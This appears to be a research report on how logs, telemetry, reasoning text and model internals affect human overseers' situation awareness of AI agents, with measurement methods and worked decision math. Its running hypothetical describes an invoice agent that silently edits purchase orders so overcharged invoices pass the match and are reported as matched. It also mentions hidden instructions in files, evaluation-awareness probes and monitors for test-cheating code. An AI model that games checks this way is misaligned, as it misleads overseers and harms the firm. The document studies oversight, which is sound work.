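# Human situation awareness in overseeing AI systems: what logs, telemetry and internals add

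## What an overseer needs to know, and what each level of access shows

Situation awareness is what a person knows, from moment to moment, about the state of the thing they are responsible for. American fighter crews reportedly used the phrase decades before psychologists adopted it. Most researchers now use a definition that Mica Endsley, a human-factors engineer, published in 1988. It has three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what they will do in the near future. Researchers have since applied the idea to air traffic controllers, anaesthetists, ship's officers and nuclear plant operators, many of whom spend much of their working day monitoring machinery that does what people once did by hand.

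An overseer is a person who monitors an AI system and can accept, correct or stop what it does. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a research review focused mainly on military operations, says an overseer may need to know the system's status and goals, its progress on the task, whether its data are sound, how confident it is, whether it is able to do the job, and what it will do next. The review also cites a meta-analysis by Endsley that found 47 studies in which situation awareness predicted performance. That count includes only studies that found the link, so it can't be used to work out how often other studies looked for the link and did not find it.

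In this report, "situation awareness" always refers to a human's awareness. AI researchers use the similar term "situational awareness" for a language model's ability to reason about its own context, deployment setting and role, a usage that *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) adopts from earlier work. A model that can tell a test from real use has some situational awareness.

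### The invoice agent

Suppose a mid-sized firm runs a language-model agent every night to reconcile its invoices, using a model it rents from a provider. The agent opens each supplier's invoice, finds the purchase order, compares the amounts, and either clears the invoice for payment or sets it aside with a query. It can also edit purchase orders, because it has to record partial deliveries. In the morning, an accounts supervisor finds a summary listing 391 of the 400 invoices as matched and 9 as queried, and the payments go out at noon.

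During the night the agent found an invoice for €4,820 against an order for €4,280. It changed the order to €4,820, compared the two, and cleared the invoice. It handled five other invoices the same way. The summary lists all six as matched, which is strictly true after the edits. This is a silent defect, an error that no visible check or alarm reveals.

At Endsley's first level, the supervisor would know that the agent had changed the amounts on six orders. She might think nothing of it, since clerks correct typing errors in orders every week. At the second level, comprehension, she would understand that orders are compared with invoices to catch overcharging, and that the agent had disabled this check by editing the orders.

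The easy part of projection is that the payments will go out at noon. Predicting what the agent will do tomorrow is harder, because that depends on why it made today's edits. Perhaps one supplier's invoice files contain hidden text that instructs any software reading them to update the order, in which case the problem will be limited to that supplier. Perhaps the model generally treats mismatches as typing errors, in which case it will make similar edits wherever amounts differ. Or the provider may have switched to a new version of the model last week, so that eleven months without errors are a poor guide to the twelfth. The supervisor can hold today's payments without knowing which explanation is true, but she can hardly predict next week's errors.

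### Six levels of access

An access level describes what information about the system an overseer can see. Writers on auditing usually sort access into black, grey and white boxes, but they draw the lines in different places. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a position paper on investigating AI incidents, uses "grey box" for access to the deployment logs, prompts and tool-call records but no model internals. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a partial view inside the model, such as some of its activations or the probabilities it assigns to words. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts logs and training data in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access. A reader told only that an overseer has grey-box access therefore cannot tell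 whether she sees the agent's log or its activations. It is safer to name the information itself, starting with what nearly every overseer sees and ending with what hardly anyone outside the developer sees.

The first level of access is to the outputs, which here are the morning summary and the cleared invoices. The supervisor has all of these, suppliers have some of them, and a regulator who arrives after an incident may start with little else. The outputs don't show the edits. The supervisor can still check a sample of matched invoices against the order confirmations in her own mailbox, which the agent cannot alter. But if 6 of the 391 are bad and she checks 20 at random, her chance of finding any is about 27 per cent. Whether she should do more than this depends on how unsure she should be after reading the summary alone.

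The action log records the steps the agent took: files opened, records read, records changed. It shows the six edits, with their times and the old and new amounts. This level of access makes the biggest difference to the supervisor because it makes the fault visible, and anybody who understands why firms match invoices to orders can work out the rest. The log does not give the reason for the edits, and it may also lack the text that the agent took in from each file. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that the full context presented to a model (instructions, prompt, retrieved documents) is usually lost after the request unless somebody saves it. A hidden instruction in a supplier's file would be lost with it. The firm that deploys the agent usually holds the action log, if there is one. Dehghantanha and Homayoun observe that the main constraint on logs is often whether they exist at all.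 The EU's AI Act addresses this gap for high-risk systems by requiring them to record events automatically.

Reasoning text is what a language model writes before or between its actions. For the €4,820 invoice, it might include a remark that two digits in the order look transposed and need correcting. That would be very useful to the supervisor because it favours the typing-error habit over the hidden instruction as the explanation, which helps her decide where to look next. But the model generates this text the same way it generates everything else, and nothing guarantees that the text gives the real cause of the edit or mentions the edit at all. Access to reasoning text also varies. A firm that rents a model gets whatever its provider passes on, which can be the full text, a summary or nothing. Charnock and colleagues describe outside evaluators' access to it as a recent improvement in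 some evaluations, whereas *Frontier AI Auditing*, from the same month, says evaluators seldom or never receive it. On either account, access was not routine at the start of 2026.

Telemetry means measurements taken while the system runs, such as confidence scores, error counts and resource use. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) compares such instruments to a car's speedometer, which gauges speed better than the driver's own senses. For the invoice agent, a counter of edits to purchase orders would quickly alert an overseer by showing a jump in edited amounts from zero to six overnight. A match-confidence score would be misleading, because the agent compares the amounts after it has edited the order. The amounts then agree to the cent, and the six bad invoices score as high as any in the batch. Telemetry covers only what somebody thought to measure, and it does not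 show what caused a change. It also tends to appear on dashboards used by the firm's engineers or the provider's operations staff, where an accounts supervisor is unlikely to look.

Internals are the model's weights, the activations it computes while processing a text, and any features that researchers extract from them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that in all six models studied, a linear probe (a simple classifier that takes activations as its input) separated test prompts from deployment prompts with a score above 0.7 at the best layer, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A similar probe might detect when a model alters a record so that a check will pass, and so might pick out the six edits even if the reasoning text called them corrections. But a score of 0.7 means that, given one prompt of each kind, the probe ranks the pair correctly seven times in ten,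 which is too weak on its own to justify delaying a bank run.

Activations are also the most short-lived evidence in Dehghantanha and Homayoun's ordering, since the hardware may overwrite them within a single request. Even the provider, who owns the weights, will not normally have last night's activations. It would have to rerun the case, and the agent might behave differently the second time. Usually only the provider has access to the model's internals. The accounts supervisor has none, and outside evaluators get it only as an exception.

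The last level of access is the training data. It would show whether the provider had trained the model on examples of clerks who adjust orders to fit invoices, which would be the best possible evidence of a general habit, but it contains nothing about last night. Techniques for tracing a behaviour to particular training examples are approximate in large models, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun want investigators to treat the results as indicators rather than proof. The original developer usually keeps the data, although a firm that has fine-tuned a model will have the examples it used.

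Dehghantanha and Homayoun devised a case in which an assistant at a financial advisory firm begins to steer clients toward a fraudulent product. The provider traces the behaviour to poisoned training examples with high confidence. The firm, working from logs, prompts and tool records, can show with medium confidence that the recorded policy checks ran as configured and that a suspect document alone does not reproduce the behaviour. The regulator can show that the harm is systematic but cannot tell whether it comes from the model or its inputs, and meanwhile the provider has updated the model. They conclude that the evidence that best explains an incident is often the hardest to reach for the party the incident affects first.

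The case is fictional, and they say nobody has yet evaluated their procedure on a body of real investigations, so the ranking is only a reasoned expectation. It is also meant for investigators, who want to know why something happened. The accounts supervisor has to notice the six edits before noon and stop them. The action log, which her own firm already holds, is more useful for that than the model's weights.

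### From access to awareness

An overseer may have the log and still know nothing about the edits. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the most usable account of what has to happen in between. Its framework for human oversight, developed by twenty researchers from psychology, law, computer science and neighbouring fields, separates monitoring from intervention. Monitoring means continuously observing a system's behaviour and outputs and comparing them with a benchmark, such as a performance threshold or a professional norm. Intervention is what the overseer does once monitoring has revealed a risk: correcting an output, halting the process, passing the case to someone else, or having the system retrained.

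They treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which the overseer looks for cues that something is wrong and accumulates evidence until she has enough to act. She can err by missing a bad invoice or by holding up a good one. The standard measures separate how well she tells the two apart from how readily she raises the alarm. Extra information might help her tell them apart, or it might just make her readier to raise the alarm, so that she catches more bad invoices but also stops more good ones.

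In the framework, successful monitoring has three preconditions. First, the information must be accessible to the overseer in time. A log that sits in the IT department's system and reaches accounts at two in the afternoon arrives two hours after the payments have gone out. Second, the overseer must detect the relevant cue, and six edits in a log of three thousand lines are easy to miss. Third, she must interpret the cue correctly. Gaube and colleagues list prior beliefs, experience and the perceived consequences of errors among the factors that shape interpretation, and here all three make correct interpretation harder. The supervisor knows that the agent edits orders to record partial deliveries, it has given her no trouble for eleven months, and a late payment brings an angry phone call.

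Intervention adds two more requirements. The overseer must be able to act, which takes authority, skill and willingness as well as a correct understanding of the situation, and the intervention must be feasible. The bank's overseer will probably hold six payments if the software lets her, but she may persuade herself not to act if she can only cancel all 391. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of the seminar that produced the framework, makes the same point in more philosophical terms. It lists knowledge of the situation as one condition of effective oversight, along with causal power, self-control and intentions that fit the role.

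Of these five preconditions, a new access level directly fixes only the first. It can make the second worse by surrounding the relevant cue with more material. This is the main reason to expect that giving overseers more information will often help less than hoped. Gaube and colleagues did not test that expectation. They tried their framework as a planning template in hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. It helped identify some problems, such as two overseers in hiring who might each leave the responsibility to the other, but they did not measure whether any overseer caught more errors.

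Manheim and Homewood reach a similar conclusion about logs from a governance perspective. Auditing logs for past errors works only if the audit procedure can identify what happened, and human reviewers often can't, sometimes because they lack understanding. They also want to use "oversight" only for policy and review after the fact, and to call real-time intervention "control". Most other writers, including Gaube and colleagues, use "oversight" for both. The distinction is still useful because the two jobs require different things from the same record. A log that arrives at 2 p.m. is too late to stop the noon payments, but reviewers can still use it at the end of the quarter to find that every edited order came from the same supplier, a pattern that no single morning's log would have shown.

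The EU has written part of this into law. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the AI Act requires providers to supply a high-risk system in a form that lets its overseers understand its capacities and limitations, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and override or stop it. The duty applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. An invoice agent is probably in neither group, since the Annex III areas named in Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) are ones such as recruitment, creditworthiness and law enforcement.

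## How overseers' understanding is measured

Finding out how much an overseer has taken in from a log requires testing her. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, counts 38 such tests in human-factors research, from eye-tracking measures to rating sheets that an expert fills in while watching a surgeon operate.

Any such test needs a standard to score people against. Charles Billings, in a conference commentary published in *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (Garland and Endsley, 1995), adopts a distinction between ideal, attainable and actual awareness from another speaker, Richard Pew. Ideal awareness is a perfect match between the situation and the person's picture of it. Attainable awareness is the best picture that a perfect observer could form from the information available. Actual awareness is what the person has. Billings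 treats a gap between actual and attainable awareness as a problem of training or display design, and a gap between attainable and ideal awareness as a problem of missing information.

Giving the accounts supervisor the action log immediately increases what she could know (her attainable awareness), but not necessarily what she does know (her actual awareness). A study that compares levels of access has to measure actual awareness, because measuring attainable awareness would show only that the logs contain information.

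### Freezes, live questions and self-ratings

Endsley's own method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. To use it on the supervisor, the firm would replay a night's work as an exercise. The experimenter stops the exercise at a moment the supervisor can't predict, blanks her screens and asks her what the agent has done, what that means and what will happen next. The experimenter scores her answers against the true state of the system, or against the answers of experts who know that state fully. The exercise then resumes, and the experimenter stops it again at another unpredictable moment. The result is a share of correct answers for each question, or for each of the three levels of awareness. A single total would be less useful, because someone who can recite every edit but has no idea what the edits imply could get the same total as someone with a rough grasp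 of both.

Blanking the screens stops the supervisor from looking up the answers, but it also invites the objection that SAGAT tests memory. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, Endsley (2021) found no support for a relationship between SAGAT scores and working memory. That finding doesn't answer another objection, which is that a supervisor doesn't need to memorize a log of three thousand lines. If she knows exactly where to look for edited orders, she is well placed to catch them even if she can't say how many there were.

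The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) allows for this. The task keeps running and the displays stay visible while the experimenter, or a colleague helping with the experiment, asks one question at a time. The supervisor can postpone each question until she has time, and she may look up the answer. The experimenter records whether she is right and how long she takes, on the theory that someone who already knows the answer, or knows where to find it, will respond faster than someone who has to search for it.

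Response time is an imperfect measure of understanding. A busy person answers slowly however much she knows, and Endsley found that SPAM scores correlate with workload. People who can postpone a question also tend to answer it when things are quiet, so the method samples their better moments. Comparisons between access levels are harder still, because a supervisor with a long log has more to search than one with a one-page summary. She might take longer to answer the same question even if she understands the night's work better.

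Endsley's meta-analysis compared how often SAGAT and SPAM detected a difference in awareness that the experimenters had expected, such as between a good display and a poor one. SAGAT did so in 85.5 per cent of 152 studies, and SPAM in 64 per cent. Some of the SAGAT studies had departed from the method by stopping the task only once or twice, asking questions only at the end, or adding all the answers into one score. SAGAT detected the expected difference in 94 per cent of the 64 studies that used it as intended.

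These figures favour SAGAT, but they may overstate its advantage. They assume that the expected difference existed. If a new display did not help anyone, a test that found no difference was right but was counted as a failure. Experiments that find the expected effect are also easier to publish, and the person who compared the two methods had invented one of them. Still, *Measuring Situation Awareness* reached a similar conclusion from a wider set of reviews and recommends SAGAT as current best practice, while noting that the evidence on its reliability is thin. In one study of nursing students, a standard index of the questions' internal consistency ranged from 0.37 to 0.72, and researchers usually want at least 0.7.

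Critics of SAGAT most often object that it interrupts the task. Endsley found no harm to performance or workload in any of the 11 SAGAT studies that checked. Surprisingly, 6 of 15 studies found harm from SPAM, which was meant to be the gentler method. *Measuring Situation Awareness* also reports a construction study in which SPAM was less intrusive than SAGAT, and cites reviewers who worry that a freeze changes the awareness it is meant to measure. That worry seems reasonable for an overseer. A supervisor who is asked about altered orders learns that they matter, and she will look for them as soon as her screens come back. Asking about many different things at random times weakens this hint. A more careful experiment would also include some sessions without questions, to see whether people catch as many errors in those.

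Eye tracking avoids the interruption. It could show that the supervisor looked at the six edits, and for how long, but not whether she took them for partial deliveries. It therefore measures situation awareness only at the level of perception.

The cheapest method is to ask people how aware they were. The Situation Awareness Rating Technique, or SART, does this after the task, with ten ratings from 1 to 7 in its usual form. The ratings fall into three groups. Demand covers how unstable, complex and variable the situation was. Supply covers the attention the person had to give: alertness, concentration, how widely she spread her attention, and spare mental capacity. Understanding covers the quantity and quality of the information she received and how familiar the situation was. The Inclusive Interaction Lab's *Situational Awareness Rating Technique (SART)* questionnaire words one demand item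 as "How changeable is the situation?", with 1 for very stable and 7 for highly unstable. The experimenter adds up each group and, as the guide *Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART)* sets out, combines them:

Awareness = Understanding − (Demand − Supply)

Suppose the supervisor has read only the morning summary and doesn't know about the six edits. The morning seemed quiet, so her demand ratings add up to 6. She was alert and had attention to spare, which gives a supply of 20, and she felt well informed, which gives an understanding of 17. Her score is 17 − (6 − 20) = 31, on a scale from −14 to 46. If she then reads the log and finds the edits, her understanding rises to 19, but the morning looks much more complicated, so demand rises to 12. Her score falls to 27 even though she has learned that something was wrong, because demand rose more than understanding.

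These ratings are invented, but the evidence on SART is consistent with them. In an earlier meta-analysis, from 2020, Endsley found that most studies reported no significant correlation between SART and probe scores, though some found a moderate one. SART did correlate with workload and with people's confidence. *Measuring Situation Awareness* adds that the outcome affects the ratings, so people who did well tend to rate their awareness highly even when they had little. This is a serious defect for oversight, because the agent makes no mistakes on most nights and even an ignorant overseer will usually do well. Self-ratings are worth collecting as a measure of how people feel about a system, but not as a substitute for measuring what they know.

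### Whether awareness scores predict performance

Good awareness scores would matter less if they were unrelated to good decisions. Endsley's count of 47 studies includes only those that found a link between the two. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, calculated how much difference such selection makes.

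Endsley gave a paper full marks for predictiveness if at least one of its correlations between awareness and performance was statistically significant, however many others were not. The typical study had 24 participants and reported three correlations. Bakdash and colleagues calculate that a study of that size has a 41 per cent chance of getting a significant result on any one correlation if the true correlation is 0.29. If the three were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.59³, or about 80 per cent. A paper could therefore easily earn full marks even if most of its correlations were not significant.

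Endsley also averaged only the significant and nearly significant correlations, which gave 0.46. With 24 participants, a correlation below about 0.27 can't reach even the threshold for near significance, so this average excluded small effects. When Bakdash and colleagues included all 241 correlations from 38 of the same papers, the average was 0.29.

Bakdash and five co-authors (2021) combined 678 effects from 77 papers and found an average correlation of 0.26 between situation awareness and performance. This means that about 7 per cent of the variation in performance goes along with variation in awareness. Individual effects could plausibly range from −0.15 to 0.60. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, also describes the association with task performance as moderate.

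Awareness can still matter even if its average link to performance is weak. A supervisor may know about the edits but be unable to stop the payments, or may get a good result by luck without knowing about the edits. Some studies probably also asked about things that had little bearing on the task. But because the link is weak, an experimenter who finds that logs improve awareness still has to measure whether they improve decisions.

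### Questions about an AI system

In SAGAT, pilots answer questions about altitude and fuel. Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah of MIT published a framework in 2020 that uses Endsley's three levels to derive equivalent questions about an AI system. At the perception level, a user should know what the system did or is doing. At the comprehension level, she should know why, and how that relates to the system's goals. At the projection level, she should be able to say what it will do next, what it would do in a similar case, or what would have to change for it to act differently. Designers work out which of these things a particular user needs to know, build explanations that supply them, and then test the user with SAGAT-style questions.

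For the invoice agent, the questions might be these:

- Perception: Which purchase orders did the agent change last night, other than to record a partial delivery?
- Comprehension: The summary lists the €4,820 invoice as matched. What does that tell you about whether the supplier charged the agreed price?
- Projection: Tomorrow a different supplier bills €300 more than its order. Will the agent query the invoice, clear it as it stands, or change the order first?

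The right answer to the comprehension question is "nothing".

Overseers who have the log will almost always answer the perception question correctly, while those who see only the summary almost never will. An experiment that asked only such questions would therefore find that logs improve awareness, almost regardless of what the overseers understood. The comprehension question is a better test, because a person can read about the edit and still trust the match. The projection question is better still, and to score it the experimenter gives the agent the kind of invoice the question describes, preferably twenty times, because the agent may not do the same thing each time.

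Questions about causes are harder to score than questions about something like altitude in a flight simulator, which the experimenter sets and therefore knows. When a language model treats a mismatch as a typing error, there may be no one who knows why, and so no correct answer to score overseers against. Experimenters can get around this by planting the cause. For example, they can hide an instruction in one supplier's files, confirm that the agent makes certain edits only when the instruction is there, and then ask overseers to explain those edits. This works, but it limits the test to faults that somebody has thought of.

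Simulatability, a measure used by machine-learning researchers, is close to Endsley's third level. It is how well a person can predict a model's output on a given input. In a typical test, people study examples of a model's behaviour, and some people also receive an explanation. They then predict the model's output on new inputs. In a variant, they predict whether changing one detail of an input will change the output. The experimenter compares the accuracy of people who had the explanation with that of people who did not.

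People can score well at predicting a model's outputs without understanding the model. If the invoice agent clears 391 invoices in 400, a person who predicts "cleared" every time is right almost 98 per cent of the time. Someone who works out the correct answer will also predict a good model well, because the model usually gives that answer too. Neither person can foresee the model's mistakes. Experimenters can address both problems by choosing test cases on which the model often errs. They can also invent a subject that nobody knows anything about. Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, a survey of over 100 papers, describe experiments on explanations in which people had to predict the food preferences of aliens. They caution that results from artificial tasks may not carry over to real ones.

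Explanations can also leak the answer. If a model's reasoning text ends with what the model is about to do, a reader can predict the output perfectly by copying it, but this won't help her predict the next case, where she doesn't have the text.

### Telling faulty runs from sound ones

Error detection is closer to the overseer's job. The experimenter gives her a set of runs, some of them faulty, and asks her to flag the faulty ones. She could catch every fault by flagging every run, so the number of faults she catches is an inadequate score on its own.

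Signal detection theory avoids this problem. It assumes that each run looks more or less suspicious to the overseer, and that faulty runs look more suspicious on average than sound ones, with a good deal of overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the level of suspicion above which the overseer flags a run.

For example, an overseer could judge 100 runs, 20 of them faulty, from the outputs alone, then judge a comparable set using both the outputs and the logs.

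| | Outputs only | Outputs and logs |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty runs flagged, of 20 | 12 (60%) | 16 (80%) |
| Sound runs flagged, of 80 | 16 (20%) | 32 (40%) |
| Runs judged correctly, of 100 | 76 | 64 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | about 1.10 | about 1.10 |
| Criterion (c) | +0.29 | −0.29 |

d′ is the z-score for the percentage of faulty runs flagged minus the z-score for the percentage of sound runs flagged. A percentage's z-score is the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area below it. Without logs, the z-scores are 0.253 for 60 per cent and −0.842 for 20 per cent, so d′ is 0.253 − (−0.842), or about 1.10. With logs, the two scores are 0.842 and −0.253, which give the same d′. The criterion is the average of the two scores with its sign reversed. It is positive when the overseer is reluctant to flag a run and negative when she is quick to flag one.

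So the logs made this overseer more suspicious but no better at telling faulty runs from sound ones. A report that "overseers with logs caught a third more faults" would be true but misleading. If she had flagged 16 faulty runs and still only 16 sound ones, d′ would have risen to about 1.68, showing some improvement in her ability to tell them apart with the logs.

Her decisions may still have improved. With the logs, she catches four more faulty runs and holds up sixteen more sound ones, so the change is worthwhile if missing a fault does more than four times as much harm as a needless hold. Missing a payment to a fraudulent supplier probably does. But if the theory is right, her manager could have got the same result more cheaply by telling her to be more suspicious of the outputs instead of building a log viewer.

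Twenty faulty runs is also a very small sample. The 95 per cent margin around each d′ in the table is roughly 0.6 or 0.7 either way, so the experiment could easily miss a real improvement of moderate size. Detecting such an improvement reliably would require many more runs or overseers.

Even a real rise in d′ can occur without better understanding. Suppose faulty runs have longer logs because the agent makes extra edits. An overseer who flags long logs will do better than chance, but she will miss errors in short ones. Evaluators can address this by asking her to identify the step that went wrong and say what its consequence would be. These answers take longer to score, and the test again relies on questions like those in SAGAT.

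### Confidence

Calibration is the match between how confident a person is and how often she is right. To measure it, the experimenter asks the overseer to state her confidence in each judgement as a percentage, then groups the judgements by confidence level. If she is well calibrated, about 70 per cent of the judgements she made with 70 per cent confidence, for example, will be right.

Lai and colleagues describe several studies in which people predict whether a defendant will reoffend. In most, participants answer yes or no, while in others they give a likelihood from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten, which, unlike a yes or no, shows how sure they are.

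Suppose the overseer in the table was 75 per cent confident on average when she saw only outputs, and 85 per cent confident when she also had the logs. With outputs alone, she judged 76 runs in 100 correctly, so her confidence was about right. With the logs, she judged 64 correctly, so her confidence exceeded her accuracy by 21 points. An interview or a SART form would have recorded her confidence but not her errors. Research on programmers who supervise coding agents separates perceived oversight from behavioural and effective oversight for much the same reason.

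One of the 38 tools, the Quantitative Assessment of Situation Awareness, asks factual questions and collects a confidence rating for each answer. *Measuring Situation Awareness* cites a study that used it alongside SART. People who gave themselves higher SART ratings were more confident in their answers but less accurate. This is only one study, but the same pattern would be especially worrying in an overseer.

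Good calibration is not enough on its own either. If 20 of 100 runs are faulty, an overseer who calls every run sound with 80 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated but catches none of the faults. She also judges 80 runs correctly, more than the overseer in the table did with or without logs.

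## Why the gain should depend on how uncertain the outcome is

An overseer who already knows whether a run is faulty learns nothing more about that question from the log, which is the basic reason to expect extra access to help more when the outcome is uncertain. Whether it does depends on what "uncertain" means and on what the overseer stands to lose by being wrong.

### Three meanings of outcome uncertainty

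Outcome uncertainty sometimes means how often the system fails. A supervisor is much less sure whether an agent will get the next invoice right if it gets half its invoices wrong than if it gets one in a thousand wrong.

It can also mean whether a failure is visible after it happens. If the invoice agent crashes during the night, the summary stops at invoice 212 and the supervisor knows at once. If it edits a purchase order, the summary looks the same as usual. An agent could crash every second night and she would always know whether it had crashed, but an agent that silently alters one order in a hundred leaves some doubt about every invoice. If she sees only the output, how unsure she should be depends on both how often the agent fails and how visible its failures are.

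A third meaning is the uncertainty that the system reports about itself, which is evidence about the outcome but may be wrong. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had coding agents attempt 100 software tasks and asked other agents, built on the same models, how likely each finished fix was to succeed. With Gemini 3 Pro, the average estimate was 77 per cent and the success rate was 22 per cent. The figures were 73 and 35 per cent with GPT-5.2-Codex, and 61 and 27 per cent with Claude Opus 4.5. An overseer who relied on these estimates would have thought success much more likely than it was.

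Exaggeration alone would be easy to correct, because an overseer who knows that an agent is always 40 points too confident can subtract 40. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) recommends using agents' confidence scores to rank cases, but not treating them as probabilities without recalibrating them. In the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, however, even the ranking was poor. Given one successful fix and one failed fix, the reviewing agents gave the successful one the higher score only 51 to 58 per cent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

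Training can improve these reports. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes rewarding an agent for stating confidence that matched its results, which made the scores useful for sorting tasks early. But the agent learned only which tasks it would fail, not which attempts at a task would fail. An invoice agent trained this way might learn to report low confidence on handwritten invoices without identifying which ones it had misread. The positive results also come from small models in two text-based environments, and a test in a simulated web shop was inconclusive.

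### The most that a log can add

Information theory puts a limit on what extra access can add. Let Y be whether the run is faulty, O what the overseer already sees, and L the extra access, such as a log. Her remaining uncertainty is the conditional entropy H(Y|O), measured in bits. If what she sees leaves a chance p that the run is faulty, her uncertainty about that run is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

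This is one bit when p is 50 per cent, and falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 100 per cent. H(Y|O) is the average over all the runs she might see. The information gained from the log is the drop in this average:

I(Y;L|O) = H(Y|O) − H(Y|O,L) ≤ H(Y|O)

The inequality holds because the uncertainty left after reading the log, H(Y|O,L), can't be negative, so a log can't remove more uncertainty than the overseer had. If failures are always visible in the output, H(Y|O) is zero no matter how often the system fails.

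This limit applies to each question separately. If a supervisor already knows that the agent crashed, the log adds nothing on that point, but she may learn from it why the agent crashed and whether it will crash again tonight. To apply the formula to those questions, she would replace Y with the cause of the crash or with tonight's result, and she may be quite uncertain about both.

Suppose a log viewer flags 80 per cent of faulty runs and 10 per cent of sound ones, and the outputs of faulty and sound runs look identical. If 10 per cent of runs are faulty, then out of 1,000 runs the viewer flags 80 of the 100 faulty ones and 90 of the 900 sound ones. So 80 of the 170 flagged runs, or 47 per cent, are faulty.

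| Failure rate | Chance that a flagged run is faulty | Chance that an unflagged run is faulty | Uncertainty before the log (bits) | Information gained (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89% | 18% | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 47% | 2.4% | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| 1% | 7% | 0.2% | 0.08 | 0.02 |

The viewer distinguishes faulty runs from sound ones equally well in every row, with a d′ of about 2.1, but there is less to learn when failures are rare. At a failure rate of 1 per cent, even a perfect log could supply only 0.08 bits per run. An experimenter who tests the viewer on a set where half the runs are faulty will measure about twenty times as much information per run as the viewer would supply at a 1 per cent failure rate. This comparison assumes that people read the flags equally carefully at both failure rates. Experiments on monitoring automation have tested that assumption separately.

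Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, derive a related limit on accuracy. They study monitors, which are language models that read another model's reasoning text to detect problems, such as code written to cheat a test. They prove that the text can raise an ideal monitor's accuracy by at most √(2I), where I is the information the text adds about the answer, measured in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats). For the log viewer, the same formula allows a gain of up to 16 percentage points at a 1 per cent failure rate.

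The actual gain is zero. A flagged run is still 93 per cent likely to be sound, so an overseer who wants to be right as often as possible will call every run sound, with or without the log. The gain is also zero at a 10 per cent failure rate, where a flagged run is 53 per cent likely to be sound. At 50 per cent, the log raises her accuracy from 50 to 85 per cent.

Anwar and colleagues also show that reasoning text can influence what a model writes without revealing anything about the fault. For example, the invoice agent's reasoning text might determine how it words the summary but not mention the purchase orders. Showing that the text affects the output is therefore not enough to show that reading it helps an overseer.

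### When the information is worth having

Accuracy treats a missed failure and a needless stop as equally bad, but an overseer usually shouldn't. Suppose that paying a bad invoice costs the firm €500, holding a good one costs €5 in staff time, and correct decisions cost nothing. If the chance that an invoice is bad is p, then paying it costs €500 × p on average and holding it costs €5 × (1 − p). The supervisor should hold it when

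500p > 5(1 − p), which means p > 5/505, or about 1 per cent.

In general, the threshold for stopping is the harm of a needless stop divided by the combined harm of a needless stop and a missed failure. If a missed failure is 100 times as harmful as a needless stop, the threshold is 1/101. *Decision curve analysis revisited*, a paper on medical prediction models, derives the same rule for deciding whether to treat a patient. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* uses a threshold to infer the relative harms. A man who would accept a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20 per cent regards a missed cancer as four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy.

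The log has value only if it moves some invoices across the threshold. For 400 invoices, the expected costs are as follows:

| Failure rate | Best policy without the log | Cost | Best policy with the log | Cost | Value of the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Hold all | €1,000 | Hold all | €1,000 | €0 |
| 10% | Hold all | €1,800 | Hold all | €1,800 | €0 |
| 1% | Hold all | €1,980 | Hold flagged invoices | €598 | €1,382 |
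| 0.1% | Pay all | €200 | Pay all | €200 | €0 |

The log supplies the most information when the failure rate is 50 per cent, but it is worth nothing there because even an unflagged invoice is far too likely to be bad to pay. It is also worth nothing at 10 per cent, because somebody should check the agent's work by hand before it pays anyone, whatever the log shows. At 0.1 per cent, even a flagged invoice has only a 0.8 per cent chance of being bad, so the supervisor should pay it.

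At a failure rate of 1 per cent, flagged invoices are above the threshold and unflagged ones are below it. The log is most valuable very close to this rate, where, without it, holding every invoice and paying every invoice would look almost equally good to the supervisor. It has some value at failure rates between about 0.12 and 4.3 per cent, and none outside that range.

Extra access therefore provides the most information, measured in bits, when the outcome is most uncertain. But this log is most valuable at that point only if the two kinds of mistake are about equally bad, which puts the threshold near 50 per cent. When missed failures are much worse than false alarms, a log is most valuable for a system that fails rarely and silently. An experimenter who varies the failure rate can't predict which result to expect without specifying how bad each kind of mistake is.

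These calculations cover only the decision to pay or hold. Resources for the Future's *Value of Science 105* states that information creates value only when somebody can use it in a decision, such as whether to close a lake after a satellite detects toxic algae. The log may also help the supervisor estimate the failure rate after the provider switches models, and so decide whether to let the agent run tomorrow. The table leaves out that benefit, which could be larger than the one it includes.

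### Why more access should never hurt, and why it can

Having the log never increases the loss in the table. The statistician David Blackwell proved that this is true in general for an ideal decision-maker. In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), he calls one source more informative than another if, in every decision problem, a person with the first can achieve any expected losses that a person with the second can. The first source meets this condition if the second is a degraded version of it, with noise added or details removed.

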